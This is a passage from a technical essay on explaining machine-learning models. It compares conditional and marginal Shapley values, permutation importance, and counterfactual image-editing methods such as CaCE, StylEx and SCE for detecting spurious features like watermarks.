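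Frye and colleagues' histograms of the forest's outputs fit this account. When the revealed features included none of the first five, the outputs under conditional filling matched those on ordinary points. Under marginal filling, the distribution was very different, and the forest classified some points as outliers although nothing unusual had been revealed. When the revealed features included the first five, the outputs under conditional filling resembled those for real outliers, but the outputs under marginal filling did not.

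The first five features are odd only because the other fifteen all have the same value. If all fifteen changed to 0, the point would be ordinary, so they are supporting features in this example. Blaming the five is reasonable because they are the minority. If the point had ten 0s and ten 1s, there would be no such reason to blame either group.

### Estimating what usually goes together

Frye and colleagues wrote the distribution themselves, so they could apply conditional filling exactly. With real data, someone has to estimate the distribution, and 20 features give 1,048,576 possible sets of revealed features, each with its own conditional distribution.

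Their first method uses a variational autoencoder to compress records into short codes. They train a second encoder to predict the full record's code from only the revealed features, with −1 in place of the others. Decoding the predicted code gives a complete record that fits the revealed values. The same autoencoder can be used with any classifier trained on the same data.

The second method skips the records and estimates the average output directly. A surrogate network $g$ receives the revealed features $x_S$ and learns to predict what the original model $f$ outputs for the full record, by minimising

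$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x) - g(x_S)\bigr|^2 .$$

The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of $f$ over all records that share the revealed values, which is $v(S)$ under conditional filling. The surrogate has to be retrained for every new model, but it required about a tenth as many runs of the original model for the same precision.

On survey data about drug use, the lowest possible error was 0.0436. The surrogate's error was 0.0441, the autoencoder's 0.0536 and marginal filling's 0.0634. On handwritten digits, their errors were 0.0121, 0.0257 and 0.0448 respectively. Marginal filling was bound to do badly here because it isn't designed to estimate this average. More recently, Olsen and Christensen have estimated conditional Shapley values with tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained to make predictions on many kinds of table.

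### The four rules under each kind of filling

In the toy data, the values of A and B at the real input (1, 1) add up to ½ under every filling rule, so only the split between them can differ.

Under conditional filling, revealing that either feature is 1 means the other is also 1. The model then runs only on (1, 1), where every rule outputs 1, so $v(\{A\})$ and $v(\{B\})$ are both 1. The feature revealed first therefore gets the full increase of 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 0.25 under every rule.

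Under marginal filling, revealing that A is 1 leaves B equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the model runs on (1, 0) half the time. Similarly, if B is revealed first, the model runs on (0, 1) half the time.

| Rule | Marginal $v(\{A\})$ | Marginal $v(\{B\})$ | Marginal values of A and B | Conditional values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | ½ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| B alone | ½ | 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
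| A and B | ½ | ½ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Conditional filling can't distinguish between any of the four rules. Marginal filling can distinguish every pair except "A and B" and "A or B". The first feature added gets the ½ under "A or B", and the second gets it under "A and B", so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25 under both rules. Explaining (0, 0) too doesn't help, because each feature gets −0.25 under both rules.

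The missing distinction matters because, of these two rules, only "A or B" makes B a supporting feature when A changes to 0. The interaction between the features does separate these rules, at −½ and +½, but only with marginal filling, so the evidence again comes from (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. (The seesaw pattern from the loan example appears under "A or B" with either kind of filling, because the shares have to add up.)

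### Different standards of accuracy

The dispute began because the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined its values with conditional filling but approximated them with marginal filling, which was easier to compute. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warned that this approximation, which assumes independent features, can give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model. They extended the SHAP software to account for dependence. Janzing and colleagues argued that marginal filling was the right choice and that better estimates of the conditional version would make the explanations worse.

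Their reason is that only the program's inputs cause its output. Typing in a higher income leaves the savings figure as it was, so to measure the effect of fixing some inputs, the others should keep their usual joint distribution. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" means setting a value rather than observing it,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

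where $Y$ is the output and $\bar S$ contains the features outside $S$. This is marginal filling. It breaks the correlations between revealed and unrevealed features but keeps those among the unrevealed ones. By this standard, the 0.25 that conditional filling gives B under "A alone" is a plain mistake.

The best argument for conditional filling is that it relies on the model's outputs for realistic records, which are the outputs that were checked in training and that people will receive. Frye and colleagues add that unrealistic inputs can make marginal explanations misleading about whether a model is biased.

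The numerical tests don't settle which definition to use, because each side measured error against its own definition of the correct answer. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models on simulated data and on smartphone motion data, and found smaller errors with marginal filling. They took the true contribution of feature $j$ to be its coefficient times its distance from the average, $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, which for a linear model is exactly the marginal Shapley value. Aas and colleagues measured accuracy against the conditional values, which equally favours conditional filling.

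Chen and colleagues accept both definitions for different purposes, and their linear example shows how the two differ. Suppose a model outputs $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, every feature averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the conditional values become

$$\phi_1 = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \tfrac{\rho}{2} .$$

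At a correlation of 0.9, the last two are 2.45 and 2.55, so conditional filling almost hides the difference between the coefficients.

To test which kind of Shapley value helps loan applicants more, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, then changed up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable for such a model, because the marginal value measures the effect of moving one feature to its average. The test also assumed that applicants could change one feature without affecting any other, which real applicants often can't do.

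For the biological case, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 real gene measurements. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick only one feature from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. They then switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, so the model itself shared the credit among them. A biologist can therefore get some of the benefit of conditional filling by choosing a different model.

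Frye and colleagues also used their drug-use data to show why conditional values suit questions about the world. They trained 1,024 random forests, one for every subset of ten features, and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the conditional values of a single forest trained on all ten features. Frye and colleagues also show that for an ideal model, which outputs the true probability of each answer, $v(S)$ is the probability of the answer given the revealed features. The explanation then depends only on the data, as Artelt and Hammer found for plausible counterfactuals of a perfect classifier.

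Reporting both values avoids having to choose between them. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) connects the two by separating the effect of the model from the effect of dependence between features. For "A alone", switching from marginal to conditional filling lowers A's value by 0.25 and raises B's by the same amount. From both steps, a reader can tell that the model uses A and that B carries the same information. But the marginal step still relies on the model's outputs for impossible inputs.

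### Shuffling a column

The same problem affects permutation importance, an older method that Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. It shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. On the toy data, shuffling A lowers the accuracy of "A alone" from 100 to 50 per cent, and shuffling B has no effect. Under "A and B" and "A or B", shuffling either column lowers accuracy to 75 per cent. These losses follow the same pattern as the marginal Shapley values for the same reason: half of the shuffled records are (0, 1) or (1, 0).

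*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) used simple examples to show that these scores can mislead, and traced much of the error to how flexible models behave away from their training data. The direction of the error depends on the learning method and on how the features are related, so there is no general correction. The paper suggests training another model after removing or shuffling the feature. This avoids judging the old model on strange records, but it no longer measures how much that model relies on the feature. On the toy data, a new model trained without A can use B and make no mistakes, and one trained without B can do the same with A. Both features then have an importance of zero, although a model without either could only guess.

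*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives examples of what shuffling can produce, such as retired children and people who finished school before they were born. One of its strategies for restricting the changes is to transform each column to a normal distribution, replace values with "knockoffs" (artificial values that preserve the correlations), and transform the result back. The restricted measures were much better at identifying the variables that generated the data. This again tests truth to the data, and a model may not use all of those variables.

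### Keeping marginal filling within realistic records

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, looked for a compromise. Blöbaum and Minorics had argued for marginal filling with Janzing four years earlier. Their new method, ManifoldShap, keeps the idea of setting features by hand but excludes unrealistic records:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr] .$$

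Here $\mathcal{Z}$ is the region of realistic inputs. In the simplest case, the software draws the missing values from their marginal distribution, discards any record outside the region and averages the model's outputs on the rest. In practice, a second classifier scores how realistic each record is, and the software uses these scores to weight the average.

They designed it to avoid a flaw in an earlier method, which multiplied the model's output by the density of the data. For example, if two independent features have standard normal distributions and the model outputs $e^{x_1^2/2}$, multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ and leaves a function of only $x_2$. The earlier method therefore gives no credit to $x_1$, the only feature the model uses.

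ManifoldShap gives the same explanation to two models that differ only outside the chosen region. On the toy data, it is identical to conditional filling, because only real inputs remain once it discards (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both features then get 0.25 under all four rules. Taufiq and colleagues criticise conditional filling for giving similar credit to two correlated features when the model uses only one, but their method does the same here.

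When the correlation is less extreme, ManifoldShap's result depends on which records its region counts as realistic. Suppose A and B agree in 90 per cent of records, each is 1 half the time, and the model uses only A. At (1, 1), conditional filling gives A 0.3 and B 0.2. If the region includes the mixed records (1, 0) and (0, 1), which each occur 5 per cent of the time, ManifoldShap gives A 0.5 and B 0, the same as marginal filling. If the region excludes them, it gives each feature 0.25, which is further from the marginal values than the conditional values are.

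### Breakfast and a blood test

Conditional values can mislead even readers who only want to learn about the world. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a doctor measuring blood glucose to test for diabetes in a patient who has eaten breakfast against instructions. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U ,$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate at breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15 per cent of patients, and breakfast has nothing to do with who has it.

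Suppose the reading is 130. If the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrate, the expected reading is 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so the probability of diabetes is about 99 per cent. If the patient ate 100 units, the expected readings are 125 and 165, and the probability is below 0.1 per cent because the large breakfast explains the high reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore show carbohydrate lowering the probability of diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

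As a remedy, Martin and Haufe propose causal-context Shapley values, which measure the importance of one feature while setting the others by hand. If somebody sets the glucose value, it no longer carries information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets a value of zero. The breakfast figure still makes the glucose reading more informative, but the method counts this as part of glucose's importance. In a second synthetic example, ordinary conditional values made a high body mass index appear to reduce the risk of diabetes, and the new values reversed this.

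The method requires the causal relations between the features, which people seldom know in full. Its direct form also requires training two models for every feature and every set of other features. It measures importance for the real outcome rather than for a particular model's output. A good diabetes model should use the breakfast figure, and would give this patient opposite answers after a small breakfast and a large one. Breakfast is therefore a supporting feature for the prediction, but the method hides this by giving it a value of zero. The method corrects a false belief about diabetes, but a doctor checking how the model reached its answer also needs to know about the breakfast.

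### Confidence intervals for two different quantities

Most software reports Shapley values without any measure of uncertainty. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* gives confidence intervals for a conditional measure of how much of the variation in a model's output each feature explains.

In one simulation, the model outputs $2x_1 + x_3$ and ignores $x_2$, which has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. All features have a variance of 1, so the term $2x_1$ contributes a variance of 4. Knowing $x_2$ alone accounts for $0.8^2 \times 4 = 2.56$ of this, but adds nothing once $x_1$ is known. Averaging over the two orders gives a conditional importance of 1.28 for $x_2$ and 2.72 for $x_1$. Their marginal importances are 0 and 4, respectively. With 500 data points, the conditional interval for $x_2$ excluded zero in all 60 runs, and the marginal interval excluded it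 in only 5 per cent. Both results are correct because the intervals estimate different quantities, so a narrow conditional interval around 1.28 is not evidence that the model uses $x_2$.

The intervals are also least reliable for strongly correlated features. With independent features, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value between 91 and 96 per cent of the time. In the example above, they did so only 77 per cent of the time for $x_1$ and 70 per cent for $x_2$. In another simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the figures fell to 73 and 68 per cent, and more data did not solve the problem. The intervals also became less reliable when the form of dependence in the data differed from the one the software assumed.

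The paper recommends reporting one importance for a whole group of features when their correlation is about 0.9 or more. This seems sensible, because we can't tell from the data how to divide the credit within the group. On the toy data, A and B together get ½ under every rule and both kinds of filling. However, a group score can't show which feature in the group supports a decision.

### What reviewers did with the explanations

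Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of filling matters to the people who use the explanations. They compared eight versions of the Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases covered fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Each reviewer saw the model's risk score, usually with a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and decided whether the case was risky. For comparison, some cases came without an explanation.

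No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, conditional values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 per cent, and marginal values raised them by 11 per cent, which could be chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may make people trust their decisions more without improving them. But the accuracy estimates are imprecise. For conditional values, the data are compatible with odds of a correct decision anywhere from about a third lower to about 40 per cent higher.

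Reviewers rated explanations clearest when they came from a version that fills in each missing feature independently. This breaks even the correlations that ordinary marginal filling preserves, so the explanations they rated clearest came from some of the least realistic inputs. Perhaps explanations that treat features one at a time are easier to follow. Clarity ratings don't measure whether an explanation is right about the model.

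The study is a weaker test of conditional filling than of marginal filling. To produce explanations in milliseconds, it used a neural network to approximate the slower Shapley calculation. The network's most important feature matched that calculation's 80 per cent of the time for marginal values but only 63 per cent for conditional ones. The top feature in a conditional chart may therefore have been wrong, even by the conditional definition, in more than a third of cases. Reviewers were still more confident with conditional charts than with no chart.

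## Edited pictures: separating one visual feature from those that change with it

A smile in a photograph covers thousands of pixels, and a person who smiles also raises their cheeks and often opens their mouth. Testing whether a classifier uses the smile requires a second picture of the same face without the smile. If the output changes, the cause could be any other difference between the two pictures.

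### Causal Concept Effect

Suppose cars and bicycles usually appear together in a collection of street photographs, but a classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without using the cars. Removing the cars would leave its answers almost unchanged. A method that looks for things that accompany the answer "bicycle" would still report cars. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, use this example to argue for measuring the effect of a concept, meaning any visual property that people can name, by adding and removing it:

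$$\text{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g\bigl[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_g\bigl[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)\bigr] .$$

Here $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for the picture $I$, $C_0$ is 1 if the concept is present, and $g$ is the process that turns concepts into pictures. "Do" means somebody sets the value. Without "do", the formula compares ordinary pictures that contain the concept with ordinary pictures that don't. Goyal and colleagues use this version as their correlational baseline.

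In the toy data, the correlational difference for A is 1 under all four rules. The causal effect is 1 under "A alone", 0 under "B alone" and ½ under both "A and B" and "A or B". Like the marginal Shapley value, it shows whether A matters but doesn't distinguish between the last two rules, so it doesn't show whether B is keeping a particular example in its class.

The definition assumes that one concept can change without changing any of the others. Goyal and colleagues point out that this can fail when concepts exclude each other. For example, making a bearded face clean-shaven also removes the beard.

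To test the measure, they built pictures in which they controlled the concept. In one set, each picture shows a single bar, and the classifier has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones while the bar's colour is correlated with its direction. In another set, they pasted a cut-out object, such as a dog, onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two scenes, which are easy to confuse, because the classifiers ignored the object when the scenes were easier to tell apart. Recolouring the bar or removing the object gives the concept's true effect on the classifier.

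They then estimated the effect with a conditional variational autoencoder, an image generator that takes the concept and the class as separate inputs, along with a code for everything else. For one estimate, they generated pairs of pictures from the same code, one with the concept and one without. For the other, they started from a real picture and regenerated it with the concept reversed. The percentages below show how often the concept (red, or the pasted object) appears in each class.

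| Pictures | True effect | Generated pairs | Edited real pictures | Correlational difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Scenes, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Scenes, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Scenes, 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

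The correlational figures for the bars provide almost no information about the classifier. If the two classes are equally common, a perfect classifier that ignored colour would score 0.20, 0.98 and 0.64 in the three rows, because red bars are more often horizontal. The measured values are 0.21, 1.00 and 0.69.

Goyal and colleagues also compared their measure with TCAV, an established method that finds a direction in the network's activations for a given concept. In the first row, TCAV gave the colour a score of 0.76, although the colour's true effect was zero. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a TCAV score measures how often the class score rises along the direction, not by how much.

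Estimates from generated pairs were consistently close to the true effect, but estimates from edited real pictures were often about half of it, and once about a tenth. This is a problem for explaining one person's photograph, because the explanation has to start from that photograph.

The generator can also reintroduce the original problem. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a generator trained on the street photographs may add cars whenever it draws bicycles, and they suggest two checks. The first treats the class itself as the concept, which should have a large effect, and gave 0.152 on coloured digits, against a maximum of 0.2. The second uses a dummy concept assigned at random, which should have no effect, and gave 0.003. Both results are reassuring about the generator in general, but neither tests for stray cars, because a random dummy has no correlated feature that could change with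 it.

### StylEx and attributes without names

Causal Concept Effect requires someone to name the concept first. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) wanted to discover visual attributes that nobody had thought of. Their system, StylEx, builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator controlled by a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Earlier work had found that one coordinate often controls one visible attribute. Ordinary StyleGAN2 training doesn't specifically encourage the generator to draw the details that a particular classifier relies on, so Lang and colleagues included the classifier in the training.

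For each training picture $x$, an encoder produces a code, the software attaches the classifier's output $C(x)$ to it, and the generator draws a picture $x'$ from the two together. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\bigr] .$$

The first term rewards realistic pictures, the second keeps the generator's response to its inputs regular, and the third penalises differences from the original. The last term measures how much the classifier's output differs between the new picture and the original. When Lang and colleagues trained the generator on retinal scans without the classifier, it produced only healthy eyes, so it could not have shown what the classifier identified as disease.

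A search called AttFind then looks for coordinates that move the decision towards a chosen class:

1. It takes pictures that the classifier puts in another class, shifts every coordinate up and down in each of them, and records the change in the chosen class's score.
2. It keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect, ignoring coordinates that raise the score in both directions.
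3. It sets aside the pictures on which this coordinate had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest.

StylEx can explain a single picture by listing the attributes that have the largest effects when each is changed alone. It can also build a set of attributes by repeatedly adding the one that helps most, given the changes already made, until the class flips.

Lang and colleagues measured how many of 1,000 pictures they could flip by changing up to ten attributes.

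| Classifier | StylEx | Same search, generator trained without the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% |

Including the classifier made little difference for faces but a large difference for leaves and retinas, where the details that distinguish the classes are small. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that it took 40 attributes to change the classification of 94 per cent of the pictures.

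They also tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute changing, then picked which of two further animations showed the same attribute. They were right 92 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the classifier. Other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For the top attribute of the age classifier, all of them used the word "glasses".

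These tests show that Lang and colleagues found recognisable attributes, but not that each attribute changes only one visual feature. A coordinate that always added glasses and slightly aged the skin would be just as easy to recognise, and people asked for the most prominent change would still write "glasses". The training objective also doesn't penalise two features for changing together. A flip shows that the whole edit changed the classifier's decision, but the word people choose for the edit may describe only part of it.

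### When only a set of edits changes the class

In one example, the classifier labels a leaf as sick. Changing any one of three attributes barely raises the probability of "healthy", but changing all three flips the decision. This can happen in at least two ways.

The effects of the edits may simply add up. Suppose the score for "healthy" starts at −5, each edit adds 2, and the leaf is classified as healthy when the score is above zero. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, the probability of "healthy" is 1 per cent at the start, 5 per cent after one edit, 27 per cent after two and 73 per cent after three. The first edit seems to have almost no effect, although it adds as much to the score as each of the others.

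The attributes may also be substitutes. If the classifier calls a leaf sick whenever it has at least one of three symptoms, removing one or two symptoms from a leaf that has all three doesn't change the decision, but removing all three does. This is the rule "A or B or C" from the loan example.

Either way, a leaf with one attribute changed stays in the "sick" class because of the other two attributes together. Neither is a supporting feature on its own, so, as in the loan example, a "because" clause that named just one of them would be wrong.

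Comparing the separate effects with the joint effect distinguishes the two cases. In the first case, each of the three separate effects on the score is 2 and the joint effect is 6. In the second, the separate effects are all zero and the joint effect is large. The comparison has to use scores, because probabilities make even purely additive effects look like an interaction. StylEx already records scores, and Lang and colleagues report that each of the three leaf attributes changed the score significantly on its own, which fits accumulation better than substitution.

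But StylEx is also less likely to find substitutes. If none of the possible first edits has any effect, the step-by-step search has no basis for choosing one. AttFind would list the symptoms only if enough other leaves had just one of them.

### Running the edited picture through other classifiers

One way to detect a side effect is to run other classifiers on the edited picture. If an edit meant to remove a smile also changes the output of an eyebrow classifier, the eyebrows have probably changed too. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, turned this check into a measurement.

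They compress a picture into a code with an autoencoder and move the code in the direction that lowers the output of the classifier under study, $f_b$. They stop when the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise. Then they compare $f_b$ with another classifier, $f_1$, on the pictures before ($x$) and after ($x'$) the edit:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{f_1(x') - f_1(x)}{f_b(x') - f_b(x)} .$$

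A value near 1 means the two outputs fall together, 0 means the second classifier's output doesn't change, and a negative value means it rises.

To check the method, they built a faulty smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an eyebrow classifier to a normal one. On one face, the relative change for arched eyebrows was 0.01 with the normal classifier and 0.97 with the faulty one. The method clearly detected the planted fault, but this was an easy case because the same eyebrow classifier was used both to create the fault and to detect it. Relative change also measures how much a second feature moved, not how much the decision depended on it. The eyebrow output has a weight of 0.3 in the faulty classifier, so it accounts for only 0.3 × 0.97, or about 29 per cent, of the fall in that classifier's output.

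The method also found dependences between classifiers that differ from the correlations in the data, so those correlations alone would have been misleading. Among celebrity photographs, the labels "male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated, but edits aimed at one classifier hardly changed the other's output. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are only weakly correlated, yet their classifiers' outputs changed together.

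Cohen and colleagues interpret joint movement as a sign that the two classifiers use the same features, but there are other possible explanations. The autoencoder may be unable to change one feature without the other, in which case the side effect comes from the editing tool. The second classifier may also respond to something other than what its name suggests. Cohen and colleagues give the example of cow and chicken classifiers that both lower their output when they detect a beach. This is a greater concern for their 40 face classifiers, which differ only in their last layer. A quirk in the shared layers could change many outputs at once, and those changes would look like independent evidence.

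A second edit would help decide between these explanations. If the smile edit also moved the eyebrows, an engineer can edit the eyebrows alone and check whether the smile classifier reacts. If it doesn't, the eyebrow movement was a harmless side effect. Separately trained classifiers would make better detectors, but even they can detect only the features they were trained to recognise.

### Features missing from the list

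Some recent generators have controls for named concepts, which should make clean edits easier. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, insert a small network into the middle of an already trained generator. The network translates the generator's internal state into a list of concepts, lets the user change one, and translates the list back. During training, another classifier labels the edited picture, and the loss penalises any mismatch with the requested list. This discourages smile edits that also add lipstick, but only if lipstick is on the list.

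For high-resolution faces, the main list had eight entries, including "smiling", "male", "heavy makeup" and "high cheekbones". Neither hair colour nor skin colour was among them. Kulkarni and colleagues found that both sometimes changed along with the requested concept when they pushed an edit further than usual. With $c$ for the original list and $c'$ for the edited one, they set

$$\hat{c} = (1-\alpha)\,c + \alpha\,c' ,$$

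where $\alpha = 1$ is the normal edit. The unwanted changes appeared in some of the pictures with $\alpha$ above 1, such as 1.2 or 1.4, so this is not evidence that ordinary edits usually change a person's skin colour. It does show how a feature outside the list can change without the training objective registering it.

Kulkarni and colleagues' success measure also fails to detect unrequested changes, as they acknowledge. It counts how often a classifier finds the requested concept in the edited picture, so an edit that adds a smile but also changes the hair still counts as a success. Their human evaluation doesn't detect these changes either, because participants only clicked on the pictures that showed the requested concept.

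Part of the remedy may be to include extra numbers for concepts that nobody listed. The inserted network has 40 of these, which have no assigned meaning and stay fixed during an edit. Kulkarni and colleagues looked at the pictures that activated some of them most, and found one that responded to earrings and another to sunglasses. If the extra numbers also capture hair colour, keeping them fixed should help preserve it, but nothing guarantees that they do.

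A longer list would not solve everything either. Raised cheeks are part of many smiles, so keeping "high cheekbones" fixed when "smiling" changes may require a face that no one can make. Somebody has to decide whether the raised cheeks are a side effect or part of the smile, because this can't be determined from the data.

### Letting other attributes change on purpose

In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) treat these extra changes as an advantage. Their method trains a network to move a face's code so that one attribute changes, penalising large movements but not constraining the other attributes. They note that several attributes change at once in their pictures and take this as a sign of realism. PIECE's drawing step similarly lets correlated features change together.

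From these pictures they calculate two scores for a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not. Let $a$ mean that an attribute is present and $\hat{a}$ that it is absent, with $y$ for "attractive" and $\hat{y}$ for "not attractive". Then

$$\text{necessity} = P(\hat{y}_{A \leftarrow \hat{a}} \mid a, y), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = P(y_{A \leftarrow a} \mid \hat{a}, \hat{y}) .$$

Necessity is the chance that a face with the attribute would stop counting as attractive if the attribute changed. Sufficiency is the chance that a face without the attribute would start counting as attractive if it were added. Both scores attribute the whole effect of the edit to one attribute. The calculation assumes that the explanatory attributes are independent, which contradicts the reason for letting them change together. Alipour and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption and admit that their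 method does not effectively separate the attributes' effects.

The scores were checked against a simple model with known coefficients. Being male, having a moustache and being bald all counted against attractiveness in the model, and increasing any of them scored high on necessity. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three attributes tend to occur together and have coefficients of the same sign. If adding a moustache also makes a face look more masculine, the moustache could get a high score even if its own coefficient were zero. A better test would use two correlated attributes with coefficients of opposite sign.

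Someone who wants to know how the classifier treats the kinds of face that have moustaches can learn something from the realistic edit, so I would not call it wrong in itself. But Alipour and colleagues present the score as the causal contribution of one attribute, and for that purpose the other changes are errors.

### A watermark instead of a smile

An edit can also change the predicted class without changing the feature the class is named after. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the researchers added a watermark to the lower right corner of celebrity photographs and trained a classifier to recognise smiles. In one version of the data, 98 per cent of the smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98 per cent of the others had a faint one.

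The study shows two counterfactuals that change the label from "not smiling" to "smiling". In one, the mouth changes to a smile, while in the other the mouth stays the same and the watermark becomes bolder. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the pictures makes this obvious, but somebody who saw only the label "smiling" would assume that the face had changed.

The reproducibility study calls the second picture a false counterfactual, because the person in it isn't smiling. But the picture still correctly shows that changing only the watermark changes the classifier's output. The bold watermark is a supporting feature of the class "smiling" that no description of a smile would include. The study's heat maps, which mark the regions that contributed to a decision, also suggest that the classifier doesn't use the mouth at all for some faces in the "smiling" class.

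Ordinary testing would hardly have revealed this, because a rule based only on the watermark would get 196 of the 200 validation pictures right. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, the same rule would be right half the time.

The false counterfactuals can also help repair the classifier. The study tests a procedure in which a person or a reliable model checks each edited picture and gives the false ones their original label. The unsmiling face with the bold watermark then goes back into the training data as "not smiling", which adds a combination that was rare there before. This works only if the editing tool can produce such pictures.

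### Realistic pictures and revealing ones

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that researchers have concentrated too much on making counterfactuals realistic and close to the original. In their view, a poor picture that clearly shows which features the classifier uses is arguably more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't. They also point out that realistic edits can mislead, because a classifier's output can have small local irregularities among realistic pictures, and a search for the smallest change may exploit one of them.

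The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) first trains a copy of the classifier whose output changes more smoothly. It then searches for a counterfactual by following the copy's output through a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and stops when the original classifier's prediction changes. SCE restores parts of the picture that don't need to change. When it searches for a second counterfactual, it blocks the changes used in the first.

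They tested SCE on smiling faces with a copyright tag in the corner, much like the watermark. A rival method, DiME, flipped the classifier's decision on 88.5 per cent of the pictures, but only 12.4 per cent of those flips also worked on a newly trained copy of the classifier. SCE flipped 94 per cent, and all of its flips worked on the copy. This comparison favours SCE, since its search already relies on such a copy. A real fault that exists only in the original classifier would fail the test, just as a pocket in the bank's random forest could disappear after retraining.

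A second test is harder to dismiss. Bender and colleagues used each method's counterfactuals to repair the classifier with the relabelling procedure described above, then measured its errors on pictures without the false correlation. Repairs with SCE's pictures removed 69.6 per cent of the errors, compared with 37.8 per cent for ACE, another rival, and 3 per cent for DiME. With a different type of network, SCE's figure dropped to 30.9 per cent, still the best of the four methods tested.

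Blocking earlier changes is particularly useful for finding supporting features. SCE could flip a blond-hair classifier's decision by darkening the hair or by changing masculine or feminine features. If each edit works alone, the classifier resembles "A and B", because the face needs both features to stay in the "blond" class. The counterfactual "If only the hair had been darker" is then true but leaves out the other feature the classifier requires. The second edit may also have darkened the hair slightly, which would be worth checking.

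*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different kind of misleading picture. Many searches stop just after the classifier changes its answer, but the classifier's boundary may differ from the real boundary between the classes. A handwritten 8 edited just enough for the classifier to label it a 6 may lack the features of a real 6. Their method removes the information associated with the old class from the picture's code, then adds that associated with the new class, so that the result lies well inside the new class.

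This gives a better picture of a 6, but it can make the classifier harder to understand. In the watermark data, the watermark's boldness predicts the class almost perfectly, so a method that replaces everything associated with "not smiling" would probably change the mouth and the watermark together. The result would look like a typical smiling photograph from that collection, and a viewer could not tell which change had flipped the decision. Restoring the faint watermark in the edited picture and running the classifier again would show which one did.

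## Rewritten text: telling a reward model's response to an edit from its response to the side effects

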